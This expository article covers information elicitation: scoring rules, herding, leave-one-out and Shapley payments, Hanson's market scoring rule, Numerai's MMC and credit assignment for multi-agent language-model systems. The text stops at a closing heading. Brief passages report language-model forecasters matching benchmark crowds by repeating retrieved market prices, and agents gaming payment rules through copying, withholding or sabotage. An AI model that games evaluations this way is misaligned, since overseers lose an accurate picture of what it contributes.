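# Paying agents for correct information that others lack: contribution scores, peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

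## Unique information, and why separate scores reward copying

Information elicitation, a field of economics and computer science, studies how to pay people or computer programs for telling what they know. Its oldest tools come from meteorology, where weather offices needed a way to judge probability forecasts. Later uses include customer reviews, peer grading and groups of language models that answer the same question.

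If a payer scores each of several agents on its own accuracy, an agent earns as much by repeating a good answer as by finding one, and the payer may buy the same information many times. Several proposed payment rules instead reward what an agent adds to the others' answers. Leave-one-out and Shapley payments compare the group's result with and without the agent, but the payer needs the correct answer to compute them. Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum rely on statistical relations among the answers, so the payer can use them when nobody knows the correct answer.

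### Signals, reports and the logarithmic score

A signal is what an agent privately observes or works out about the question. A report is what the agent tells the payer, which may differ from the signal. Ground truth is the correct answer, if the payer has it when computing the scores.

Suppose a question's answer, X, is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Agents A and B have the same signal, perhaps because they read the same newspaper, and it matches X 80% of the time. Agent C has a separate signal that matches X only 70% of the time, but its errors are independent of the errors in the signal A and B share.

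The payer asks each agent for a probability and applies a scoring rule, a formula that turns the forecast and the ground truth into a payment. The rule is proper if an agent gets its highest expected score by reporting the probability it believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. One improper rule, according to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), pays the agent the probability it gave to the true answer. Under this rule, Agent A, who believes its signal at 80%, expects 0.68 from an honest forecast and 0.80 from claiming certainty, so it exaggerates.

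The standard remedy is the logarithmic score, which pays log₂ q(x), where q(x) is the probability the agent gave to the answer that turned out true. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) credits the rule to work by Good in 1952. With an honest 80% forecast, A expects 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = −0.722. It expects −0.924 if it inflates its forecast to 95%, and −0.854 if it hedges at 60%. The penalty for overconfidence has no limit, since an agent that gives the true answer zero probability scores minus infinity. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends the logarithmic score partly because its values translate directly into bits of information. An agent that knows nothing and reports 50% scores −1, so A's signal is worth 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. The same calculation for C gives 0.119 bits.

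### What an agent gains by copying

Now suppose C sees A's report before making its own. C expects to gain 0.119 bits over ignorance by using its own signal, but 0.278 bits, more than twice as much, by repeating A's forecast. The payer then pays for two forecasts and learns only what A had already reported. A lemma in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) shows that, under a strictly proper rule, when agents share the same prior beliefs, the agent with more information has the higher expected score. A badly informed agent therefore gains by copying a better-informed one.

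If C already holds its signal, it scores higher by combining that signal with A's than by only copying A. When the two signals agree, X matches them about 90% of the time; when they disagree, A is right about 63% of the time. C earns 0.355 bits with a forecast that reflects this, and a payer who knows the set-up can recover C's signal from the forecast, so the group has lost no information so far.

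Information is lost when signals take effort or reports are coarse. Working alone, C raises its score by 0.119 bits. If it can see A's report, the same work raises its score only from 0.278 to 0.355, a gain of 0.077. If the effort is equivalent to losing 0.1 bits, C will work when alone and copy when it can see A's report. B's own work adds nothing to what it can learn from A's report. Coarse reports lose information even when signals take no effort. If agents may answer only 0 or 1, C's best guess is always A's answer, because A is more reliable whenever they disagree, so C's signal never reaches the payer. Since the early 1990s, economists have used the term "information cascade" for this pattern, in which people set aside what they know and follow what others have chosen.

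The clearest field evidence comes from Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs forecast company earnings. It awarded points for beating the Wall Street consensus, regardless of what a user added to other users' forecasts. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) tracked which users looked at existing forecasts before making their own. Those who looked put less weight on private information; their individual forecasts were more accurate, but the consensus was less accurate. Because people with little to contribute might be more likely to look, Da and Huang also ran an experiment with the site. They hid the other forecasts for randomly chosen stocks and users, then let the users revise. In a pilot with 13 stocks, the average blind forecast was more accurate than the average revised forecast for ten stocks, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. This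 sample is small, but the larger observational sample supports the same conclusion, and Estimize switched to blind forecasting in November 2015. According to a summary from Washington University in St. Louis, the Estimize consensus beat Wall Street's nearly 57% of the time when users could see one another's estimates and 64% when they could not.

Language models also follow one another, in some settings more than people do. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents from 13 models recommend unfamiliar songs from their lyrics, with or without a running count of earlier recommendations. When the counts were visible, recommendations moved away from the independent baseline by about nine times as much on average as in the original human experiment, and about four times as much when popular songs were also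 listed first. The comparison with people is loose, because they heard the music and downloaded it, and no song is the correct choice. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested tasks with correct answers and reports that models that reliably solved at least 70% of them gave in to a wrong group 10.4% of the time, against 32% for the people in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments. Each model conformed most on the tasks that the other models found hardest. This is sensible for an agent trying to be right, but independent signals then tend to disappear on the questions where they would help a group most.

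On forecasting benchmarks, a system that copies can look like an expert. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a system able to retrieve prediction-market prices can match the human crowd by repeating them, and proposes measuring a system's edge over the crowd. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that, on one set of market questions, the best earlier language-model system had a Brier score of 0.109 (the average squared error of its probability forecasts, so lower is better), which was worse than the 0.096 scored by the market price in its own prompt. The AIA system scored 0.075 with the same kind of access, so it did add something to the price. *The copier line*, a forum post and so a weaker source, relays a complaint from the forecasting company Good Judgment that one highly ranked model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen.

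Hiding the reports, as Estimize did, stops copying but not duplication. A and B can submit identical forecasts without seeing each other's, and separate scores pay both in full. Separate scores also steer agents towards the same sources. An agent free to choose between A's newspaper and C's will pick A's, which earns it 0.278 bits rather than 0.119, even if the payer already has that newspaper's information from someone else.

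### Being correct where others are not

Paying agents to be different would not fix this, because only being correct where others are not is worth extra pay. B is correct 80% of the time but adds nothing to A. An agent that tosses a coin disagrees with A half the time and also adds nothing. C is less accurate than B and disagrees with A less often than the coin-tosser does (38% of the time), yet it is the only one of the three that improves on A's forecast, because it is right in 70% of the cases where A is wrong.

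Information theory has an exact measure for this. The mutual information between X and a signal A, written I(X; A), is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about X:

I(X; A) = Σ P(x, a) log₂ [ P(x, a) / (P(x) P(a)) ],

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. It is zero when the two are independent. For a payer who uses the logarithmic score it equals the expected gain in score from learning A, so the 0.278 and 0.119 bits above are both mutual informations. The measure takes no notice of labels: an agent that is wrong 80% of the time carries as much information as A, provided that the payer knows to reverse its answers.

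Conditional mutual information, I(X; C | A), is how much C still tells about X to somebody who already knows A:

I(X; C | A) = Σ P(x, c, a) log₂ [ P(x, c | a) / (P(x | a) P(c | a)) ].

In the example, it is 0.355 − 0.278 = 0.077 bits for C and zero for B and the coin. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) use this quantity in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* to decide which language model to add to a group. On one medical question they describe, four models from different families, with an average accuracy of 72%, reached the right answer together, while a group with an average accuracy of 81%, mostly from one family, got it wrong. They also prove that picking the most accurate models would be the best policy if the models' errors were independent, so separate accuracy misleads a payer about whom to hire only when errors are correlated.

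### Substitutes, complements and the value of the group

The values of every combination in the example are as follows.

| Signals the payer knows | Information about X (bits) | Accuracy of the best guess |
|---|---|---|
| A, or B | 0.278 | 80% |
| C | 0.119 | 70% |
| A and B | 0.278 | 80% |
| A and C, or B and C | 0.355 | 80% |
| A, B and C | 0.355 | 80% |

Separate scoring pays for 0.278 + 0.278 + 0.119 = 0.675 bits, but the group knows only 0.355 bits. Most of the excess, 0.278 bits, comes from paying twice for the signal that A and B share. The remaining 0.042 bits come from overlap between A and C, who tend to agree because both track X, even though their errors are independent.

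Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, give a general theory of such overlaps. They start from a decision that somebody has to make and define the value V of a set of signals as the payoff that a rational decision-maker can expect after seeing them. Signals are substitutes if each adds less, or at least no more, the more of the others one already has. For two signals this means

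V(A and C) − V(A) ≤ V(C) − V(nothing),

so the pair is worth no more than the sum of the separate gains. Signals are complements if the inequality runs the other way. (Stronger versions of both definitions require the same of partial or noisy disclosures of a signal.) For a commuter wondering about an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are likely substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain depends on how close together they are.

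Two fair coin tosses are the extreme case of complements when X is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Either toss alone gives no information about X, but both together determine it. Separate scores pay each agent zero, even though the two together provide a full bit of information. Separate scoring therefore overpays for substitutes and underpays for complements, and in this example it gives neither agent any reason to look at its coin.

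Whether signals are substitutes or complements depends on how they arise and on the decision they inform. Chen and Waggoner show that, under the logarithmic score, signals that are independent once X is fixed are always substitutes, which covers A and C. Signals that are independent outright, like the coin tosses, are complements under the same score. The last column of the table shows that C never changes the payer's best guess, so C adds nothing to A for a payer who only wants a yes or no. It only helps the payer judge how confident to be. Apart from trivial cases such as identical signals, no signals satisfy the stronger definitions of substitutes for every decision. A payer therefore has to decide what the information is for before it can say what an agent has added.

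### Kinds of honesty guarantee

Payment rules differ in how firmly they support honest reporting, and the terms for this come from game theory. A strategy is an agent's plan for turning each signal it might receive into a report. A set of strategies, one per agent, is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its expected payment by changing its own strategy alone, given its signal, its prior beliefs and the strategies of the others. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, separate three guarantees:

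- Honesty is an equilibrium: an agent does best by being honest if everyone else is honest.
- Honesty is the best-paid equilibrium: in addition, no other equilibrium gives the agents more in total.
- Honesty is a dominant strategy: an agent does best by being honest whatever the others do.

Honesty can be an equilibrium without being the best-paid one. Suppose a payer without ground truth gives A and C a dollar each whenever their reports match. If A is honest, C matches it 62% of the time by reporting its own signal, 50% by always saying 1, and 38% by lying, so honesty is an equilibrium. But if both always say 1, they match every time. This is also an equilibrium, and it pays each of them a dollar instead of an average of 62 cents, but the payer learns nothing. The original peer-prediction method guaranteed only that honesty was an equilibrium. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope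 and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) modifies the method to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium, and its main result covers two-valued signals in a symmetric setting.

Even then, an agent that expects the others to say 1 regardless of what they see may do best to say 1 too, so a guarantee that honesty is a dominant strategy is more valuable. If the payer does not know the prior probabilities, no rule can pay agents strictly more for honesty than for all relabelling their answers in the same way. For example, if A and C both swap 0 and 1, they still match 62% of the time.

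The logarithmic score, applied with ground truth, makes honesty a dominant strategy because no other agent's report enters the formula. But it still rewards copying, because it elicits the agent's true belief regardless of where that belief came from. If B reads A's forecast instead of the newspaper, A's forecast becomes B's true belief, and B can honestly report it as its own.

A guarantee about reporting also doesn't ensure that the agent obtains a signal in the first place. Kong and Schoenebeck extend their framework to signals that take effort to obtain, assuming that an agent either works and gets its signal, or idles and gets noise unrelated to anyone else's signal. A copier fits neither case, because it does no work but its report always agrees with A's.

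## Leave-one-out payments and payments by order of arrival

A payer that has the ground truth can avoid paying for copies by scoring the group's forecast instead of each agent's. It combines all the reports into one forecast and scores it. Then it drops agent i's report, combines the rest and scores that forecast too. The leave-one-out payment is the difference:

payment to i = v(all) − v(all without i),

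where v is a proper score of the combined forecast, such as the logarithmic score. The payment is negative if the group would have scored better without the agent's report.

Take the three agents from the running example, and suppose that the payer knows how their signals relate and combines them by Bayes' rule. If the payer drops A's report, B's report still carries the same signal, so the forecast stays the same and A gets nothing. B gets nothing for the same reason. Without C, the group's information falls from 0.355 to 0.278 bits, so C expects 0.077 bits, which is the conditional mutual information I(X; C | A). What C receives for a single question depends on who was right:

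| A and B | C | How often | Payment to C (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 56% | +0.175 |
| right | wrong | 24% | −0.341 |
| wrong | right | 14% | +0.881 |
| wrong | wrong | 6% | −1.047 |

C earns most when it is right and the others are wrong. It loses most when it makes the same mistake as the others, because its agreement makes the group more confident in a wrong answer.

### Why the agent's interests match the group's

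Call v(all without i) the baseline. Hold the other agents' reports fixed and suppose agent i switches from one report to another. Its payment changes by

[v(all, new report) − baseline] − [v(all, old report) − baseline] = v(all, new report) − v(all, old report).

Agent i cannot affect the baseline, so any change in its report that raises the group's score raises its pay by the same amount. This also holds on average when the agent does not know the others' reports or the answer, so the report that maximises its expected pay also maximises the group's expected score. The same reasoning applies to choices the agent makes before reporting, such as how hard to work.

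The payments are not zero-sum, because their total is not fixed. In the earlier example of two coin tosses, where neither toss alone gives any information about X, dropping either report loses a full bit. The payer therefore pays each agent for one bit, or two bits in total, but gets only one bit of information. With A, B and C, the payer pays for 0.077 bits and gets 0.355. Leave-one-out payments thus underpay for substitutes and overpay for complements, while separate scores do the reverse.

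The proof requires a baseline that agent i cannot influence. That condition fails if other agents see i's report before writing their own, or if the payer used i's past reports to tune how it combines the other agents' reports. Agents can also deliberately exploit such gaps through withholding and sabotage.

The proof also doesn't establish that agents will report honestly, because that depends on how the payer combines reports. If the payer applies Bayes' rule with the correct probabilities, honest reports maximize the group's expected score, so honesty is an equilibrium. It isn't a dominant strategy, because if A reversed its answers, the payer would misread them, and C might do better by misreporting to compensate.

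If the payer combines forecasts more crudely, honest reporting may not even be an equilibrium. Suppose the payer averages A's and C's forecasts. When both favour the answer 1, A believes it with 80% probability and C with 70%, so the average is 75%, while the correct combined forecast is about 90%. Honest reports from C then add only 0.001 bits to the group's score. C does best by claiming about 89% whenever it believes 70%, which adds 0.029 bits. This exaggeration helps both C and the group, so their interests still match, but the payer no longer learns what C believes.

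### Difference rewards in multi-agent learning

The proof works for any baseline that the agent cannot affect. In the late 1990s the computer scientists David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer built a method of multi-agent learning on this fact. They studied systems such as communication networks, in which each router is a program that learns from rewards and the designer wants the whole network to perform well. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* sets out their "wonderful life utility", which pays each agent the system's performance minus what the performance would have been if the agent "had never existed". The name comes from the film in which a man sees his town as if he had never been born. To compute the baseline, the designer sets the agent's action to zero and leaves the other agents' actions unchanged.

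Researchers now often call such payments difference rewards. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives the general form, G(z) − D(the other agents' moves), where G(z) is the system's performance under the agents' joint move z and D is any function of the others' moves. According to *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026), game theorists' marginal-contribution payoff is equivalent to Wolpert and Tumer's utility. When agents collect items whose values add up, as in A and B's situation, this payoff pays each agent only for the items that nobody else has collected.

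Subtracting a baseline saves the payer money without changing the incentives. If the designer instead set the baseline to zero and paid every agent the group's whole score, the payer in the running example would owe each of the three agents 0.355 bits, or 1.065 in total.

The subtraction also makes learning easier. An agent that receives the whole system's score cannot easily tell whether its own action or somebody else's raised the score. *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* explains that the subtraction removes much of this noise. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) adds that, in practice, paying routers in a large network by overall performance means giving every router the throughput of the entire network at each step.

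*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. In its example, two agents each propose an answer, and a router uses agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's otherwise. A correct answer earns a reward of 1. One common training rule gives the reward only to the agent whose answer the router used. When both answers are correct, agent 1 receives 0.8 on average, although the system would have done equally well without it. Agent 1's leave-one-out contribution is 0 in that case, 0.8 if only agent 1 is correct, and −0.8 if only agent 2 is.

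Ben-Gal and Tong prove that paying only the selected agent trains it to get selected at its competitors' expense. They also prove that when every agent receives the full shared reward, subtracting a baseline that ignores the agent's own output doesn't change the expected direction of learning, so it can help only by reducing noise. They tested this on school-level mathematics problems with small Llama models. With nine agents, the models learned faster with a leave-one-out type of reward than with the shared reward, and could be trained at twice the learning rate. With three agents, they found no clear difference between the rewards, which makes sense if the noise from other agents grows with their number.

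### When two agents hold the same signal

Leave-one-out payments give A and B nothing, although the group would lose 0.236 bits if neither had read the newspaper. Suppose reading it costs an agent the equivalent of 0.1 bits, and C always reports its own signal. If B reads the newspaper, A loses the equivalent of 0.1 bits by reading it too. A payer that starts with both agents reading the newspaper therefore gives each a reason to stop, so both reading it is not an equilibrium.

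If neither reads, either one could gain 0.236 − 0.1 = 0.136 by starting. The stable outcome is that exactly one of them reads, which also gets the group the information with the least effort, but the payment rule doesn't determine which one. If A and B each decide without knowing what the other will do, the symmetric equilibrium is for each to read with a probability of about 58%. Both then read about 33% of the time, which wastes one agent's effort. About 18% of the time neither reads and the group loses the signal.

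The problem is smaller if the payer can assign the newspaper to one agent in advance. It is also smaller if A sometimes fails to report, because B earns 0.236 when that happens. But a payer that wants a second reader to check the first has to pay for the check separately.

### Paying by order of arrival

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, sets out a rule that pays the first holder of a shared signal in full and later holders nothing. The payer posts a starting forecast, and agents arrive one at a time. Each may replace the current forecast with its own. Once the answer is known, the agent receives

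s(new forecast) − s(previous forecast),

where s is a proper scoring rule. The previous forecast serves as the baseline. The agent cannot change it, so an agent that reports only once does best by reporting what it believes. (An agent that can return later may gain by misleading others first.) Leaving the forecast as it stands pays zero, so a copy earns nothing, and an agent with no new information expects to lose money by changing it.

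Suppose the payer starts at 50% and A moves the forecast to 80% for the answer 1. If the answer is 1, A receives log₂ 0.8 − log₂ 0.5 = 0.678 bits. Otherwise it loses 1.322 bits. A expects to gain 0.278 bits. Its payoff is the same as if it had bought two tickets, each worth 1 if the answer is 1, at an average price of 0.66, which lies between the old forecast and the new one. Hanson therefore describes the rule as an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at its current price. B arrives next, has nothing to add and earns nothing. C moves the forecast to about 90% if its signal agrees with A's, or back to about 63% if it disagrees, and expects to gain 0.077 bits.

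The payments add up neatly because each agent's new forecast becomes the next agent's baseline. All the intermediate scores cancel, and the payer's total cost is s(last forecast) − s(starting forecast), however many agents took part. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected cost cannot exceed the payer's initial uncertainty, which is one bit for a 50% forecast. Here are the expected payments in the running example under each rule so far:

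| Payment rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, relative to a 50% forecast | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.119 | 0.675 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| Market scoring rule, order A, B, C | 0.278 | 0 | 0.077 | 0.355 |
| Market scoring rule, order C, A, B | 0.236 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.355 |

Only the market scoring rule's payments add up to exactly what the group's information is worth, but an agent's pay depends on when it reports. C earns 0.119 for its signal if it reports first and 0.077 if it reports last. B earns nothing in either order, but would earn the newspaper's full value if it reported before A, so A and B each have an incentive to report before the other. With the two coin tosses, the first agent to report earns nothing and the second earns the whole bit, so each would rather wait. Shapley payments remove the effect of timing by averaging an agent's payment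 over every possible order.

The two rules also differ in who combines the agents' information. Under leave-one-out payments, the payer needs a good method of combining the forecasts, and the agents can report without seeing one another's. Under the market scoring rule, each agent combines its own signal with the current forecast, so the payer needs no such method. For example, C has to know how reliable A is, and whether their errors are related, before it can work out that their agreement justifies a forecast of 90%.

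Hanson supports his proposal with the record of ordinary betting markets. Markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official sales forecasts in six of eight cases, and the Iowa Electronic Markets were closer than major opinion polls in 451 of 591 comparisons. People in those markets traded with one another instead of with a scoring rule, so these results show that betting can pool information but do not test his payment formula. Such markets have trouble when few people want to trade, and his rule solves this. His earlier paper *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) argues that the rule works as a market maker when many people take part and as a simple scoring rule when hardly anyone does. The prediction market Polymarket used a market maker based on Hanson's rule until late 2022, then switched to matching traders with one another.

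### Weighting forecasters by their contribution

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested whether leave-one-out scores identify useful forecasters better than scoring each forecaster's accuracy separately. They scored the crowd's average forecast from 0 to 100, using a squared-error rule that gives a constant 50% forecast a score of 75. A forecaster's contribution was the crowd's score with that person minus its score without them, averaged over the questions the person answered. To predict a new event, they kept only the forecasters with positive contributions and weighted each forecaster by their contribution.

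Their main data came from a public website where, between July 2010 and January 2012, 1,233 volunteers forecast 104 events in areas such as politics, business and military affairs. Budescu and Chen calculated contributions for the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions. They predicted each event with weights based only on the other events, which gave these average scores:

| Method of combining the 420 forecasters | Average score |
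|---|---|
| Positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 88.26 |
| Positive contributors, equal weights | 86.46 |
| Everyone, equal weights | 83.73 |
| Best 220 by past accuracy, weighted by accuracy | 80.07 |
| Everyone, weighted by past accuracy | 77.35 |

Contribution weights closed about 28% of the gap between the simple average and a perfect score. Weights based on past accuracy did worse than no weights. Budescu and Chen attribute this to forecasters' accuracy scores, which tend to rise and fall together because most people do well on easy questions and badly on surprising ones. Contribution scores identify the people who were right when the crowd was wrong.

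The weights for an early event could draw on later ones, so the comparison did not strictly test forecasting. Budescu and Chen therefore added 90 new events and updated the weights only as events were resolved. Contribution weights scored 87.90 on average, against 83.56 for the simple average, and did better on 71 of the 90 events. They did worse on economic questions (78.59 against 83.73). When Budescu and Chen repeated the original analysis with a logarithmic score, the improvement over the simple average shrank from 28% to 7% of the gap.

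A second study used professional forecasts of European inflation and growth that the European Central Bank collected from 1999 to 2011. For inflation, contribution weights scored 60.97, against 57.86 for the simple average and 57.15 for spreading probability evenly over the categories. For growth, neither method beat the even spread, so the forecasters had little knowledge to extract.

The inflation data also include real forecasters like C. Of the 76 forecasters who had made at least ten predictions, 15 scored below the even spread individually but made a positive contribution to the group on average. A payer who hired by individual accuracy would have dropped them. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied the method to a multiyear geopolitical forecasting tournament and again described it as a good way to find expertise.

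The only explicit incentive in the website study was a leaderboard that ranked people by participation and accuracy. The results are good evidence that leave-one-out scores identify valuable forecasters, but because nobody was paid by contribution, they don't show how people behave when their income depends on those scores.

### Numerai's payments for contribution

Numerai, a hedge fund that says it manages about $700 million, pays people this way. Data scientists submit predictions about stocks and can stake the fund's own cryptocurrency, NMR, on them. Numerai trades on its Meta Model, which, according to Numerai's *Definitions*, is an average of the submissions weighted by stake. The ground truth arrives late, and a final 60-day score takes about 12 weeks, according to Numerai's *Scoring*.

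The formula in Numerai's *Staking* for rounds of the main tournament from August 28, 2026 is

return on the stake = 3 × CORR + 15 × MMC, limited to between −100% and +100%.

CORR measures how well the submission's predictions correlate with the stocks' later performance. MMC, short for Meta Model Contribution, measures what the submission adds. Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* gives the steps: standardise the submission and the Meta Model, subtract from the submission the part that the Meta Model explains, and take the covariance of the remainder with the outcome. In symbols,

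MMC = (1/n) Σ yₖ (pₖ − b mₖ),

where n is the number of stocks, yₖ is the outcome for stock k relative to the average, pₖ and mₖ are the standardised predictions of the submission and the Meta Model, and b is the multiple of the Meta Model that best fits the submission. A copy of the Meta Model leaves no remainder, so its MMC is zero.

Suppose a submission has a CORR of 0.02 and an MMC of 0.01. It earns 0.06 + 0.15 = 21% of its stake, while a copy of the Meta Model with the same CORR earns only 6%. For rounds from November 6, 2026, Numerai plans to switch to 8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC and raise the upper limit on the return to 200%. NCORR and NMMC are versions of CORR and MMC calculated after removing certain common patterns in stock data.

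MMC closely resembles the leave-one-out score, but Numerai derived it from how much the Meta Model's correlation with the outcome would change if a submission's stake rose slightly, rather than if the submission were removed. Two people who submit identical predictions therefore get the same MMC, and both earn money as long as the Meta Model gives their shared signal too little weight. This reduces the problem of A and B, who would each get nothing under strict leave-one-out payments.

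MMC's guarantee is weaker, however, because the Meta Model used to calculate it includes the model being scored, according to Numerai's rules for its cryptocurrency tournament. A participant with a large stake can therefore shift its own baseline, and the alignment proof holds only approximately. Numerai brought MMC back in January 2024 to replace an earlier contribution score, and one reason it gave was that its own performance had been most stable when it paid for MMC. This is the company's own account, without a controlled comparison, so the case shows that a payer can run contribution payments with real money, but not how much they improve the combined forecast.

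## Shapley payments and their use with language-model agents

A payer can end the race between A and B to report first by collecting all the reports, working out what each agent would have earned in every possible order of arrival, and paying each agent its average. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this average in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns together, and it is now called the Shapley value.

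Three agents can arrive in six orders. Their expected earnings in the running example, in bits, are:

| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.278 | 0 | 0.077 |
| A, C, B | 0.278 | 0 | 0.077 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.278 | 0.077 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.278 | 0.077 |
| C, A, B | 0.236 | 0 | 0.119 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.236 | 0.119 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.132 | 0.132 | 0.091 |

The usual formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

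φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of agents, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out agent i, including the empty group. The value v(S) is the score of the group's forecast minus the score of the payer's starting forecast. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. C adds 0.119 bits in the third of orders where it arrives first and 0.077 bits in the rest, so its average is 0.091 bits.

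The leave-one-out payment counts only what an agent adds when it arrives last, so A and B get nothing. Under the Shapley value, each gets 0.132 bits because each is the first to bring the newspaper's information in half of the orders. With the two coin tosses, whichever agent arrives second adds the whole bit, so each earns half a bit on average, compared with one bit under leave-one-out.

### What the four axioms mean for payments

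Shapley proved that only one way of dividing a group's value satisfies four conditions, known as axioms:

- Efficiency: the payments add up to the value of the whole group. The payer pays 0.355 bits for 0.355 bits of information, whereas separate scores pay too much and leave-one-out payments too little.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every group receive the same pay. A and B earn equal amounts, whichever of them reports first.
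- Null player: an agent that adds nothing to any group receives nothing. An agent that tosses a coin earns zero, however often it disagrees with the others.
- Additivity: if the payer adds up the group's scores on several questions, an agent's payment for the total is the sum of its payments for the separate questions. The payer can therefore settle each question as soon as its answer arrives.

The null-player axiom does not cover copies. B adds nothing to A, but it adds 0.278 bits to an empty group, so it is not a null player. If A and B were the only agents, efficiency would require the payer to pay out 0.278 bits in total, and symmetry would require an equal split. A payer that wants duplicates to earn nothing has to give up one of these axioms. Leave-one-out payments violate efficiency, while the market scoring rule violates symmetry because it pays one of the two duplicates in full.

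### How the incentives change

If the payer combines reports by Bayes' rule and the other agents are honest, an agent maximizes the expected score of every group it belongs to by reporting honestly, so honesty remains an equilibrium. But the agent's choice of what to find out no longer matches the full group's interest, because its pay depends partly on what it would have added to smaller groups.

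Suppose again that reading the newspaper costs the equivalent of 0.1 bits and that C always reports its own signal. If only B reads, B earns 0.257 bits. If A also reads, A earns 0.132 bits, or 0.032 after the cost of reading, although the group learns nothing new. Both agents therefore read, and one of them always wastes its effort. But the group always gets the newspaper's information, which it can lose under leave-one-out payments if the agents don't coordinate. The two readers together earn 0.264 bits, slightly more than a single reader would, so an agent can profit by entering a copy of itself.

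Shapley payments also do not fully remove the incentive to follow the crowd. If C gave up its own source and read the newspaper too, the three agents would share 0.278 bits and C would earn 0.093, slightly more than the 0.091 it earns now, but the group would lose 0.077 bits. Separate scores create a much stronger incentive to switch. Leave-one-out payments remove it because they pay a third reader of the newspaper nothing.

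### The cost of valuing every group

Calculating Shapley payments exactly requires the value of every possible group of agents, and n agents form 2ⁿ groups, counting the empty one. Three agents form 8 groups, ten form 1,024 and twenty form more than a million. The payer can manage large numbers of groups if each value takes a quick calculation on stored forecasts, but not if each value requires running several language models again.

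The standard shortcut is to sample random orders. For each order, the payer adds the agents one at a time and records how much each raises the group's score. An agent's estimated payment is its average gain across the sampled orders. The gains within each order add up to the group's value, so the estimated payments do too. In the running example, estimating A's payment from 100 random orders gives a standard error of about 0.013 bits, a tenth of the payment. For twenty agents, 100 orders take at most 2,000 valuations.

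A payer can also train a neural network to predict the value of groups. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, do this for simulated robots rather than language models. They pay out half of the total reward in equal shares and the other half by Shapley value, because errors in the estimates could otherwise leave an agent unrewarded for long periods and destabilise its training. They prove that no subgroup could do better by leaving, assuming that an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. This assumption fails when agents A and B hold the same information, because B adds nothing once A is in the group.

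### Groups that never ran

If agents write their reports separately, the payer can value any group by ignoring everyone else's reports. This is harder when agents build on one another's work. Suppose a planner writes a plan, a solver follows it and a critic corrects the result. The payer has no record of what the solver and the critic would have done without the plan. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that the same set of agents can have different effects depending on the order in which they act. Rerunning the task with a smaller team also changes what later agents read, adds random variation and requires more model calls.

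Ben-Gal and Tong distinguish two ways to define the missing values. Under removal, the payer deletes the absent agents and runs the rest. Removal works when a router chooses among several answers, but a pipeline may stop working without its solver. Under retention, the absent agents stay in the system, and the payer averages over the outputs they usually produce. Retention works for any system. In the earlier two-agent router example, removal compares agent 1's answer with agent 2's, while retention compares it with agent 1's own average answer.

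The choice matters when the credit is used to train the agents. Ben-Gal and Tong call a training signal valid if, on average, it pushes the agent in the direction that most improves the whole system's reward. They prove that every retention contribution is valid, so a Shapley value that averages them is too. They can guarantee validity under removal only for the leave-one-out contribution, which starts from the system that actually runs. A Shapley value based on removal also rewards an agent for what it would add to smaller teams that nobody will deploy, the same flaw that draws C to the newspaper.

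Ben-Gal and Tong also prove that one number per agent can account for the value of every group only if each agent adds the same amount whoever else is present. This condition doesn't hold in the running example, where A's 0.132 bits and C's 0.091 add up to 0.223, but A and C together are worth 0.355. Shapley payments therefore divide this group's value but don't show what a smaller group would be worth. For example, B receives 0.132 bits, although the payer would lose nothing by dismissing B.

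Even a valid signal can be too noisy to use. Ben-Gal and Tong measured noise by the average squared size of an agent's training updates. When agents were rewarded by their exact leave-one-out contributions, the noise was 0.37 times its level under a reward shared by all agents. When the contributions were estimated from ordinary training data, the noise was 1.9 times the shared-reward level early in training and 15.4 times later. The estimate divides by the router's probability of choosing an answer, which becomes tiny once the router is confident.

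Their experiment with nine agents avoided this problem because the router chose at random. Agents trained on estimated contributions beat agents trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. They also beat agents rewarded only when the router chose them, in 21 of 30 comparisons, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071).

### Reading credit from a single transcript

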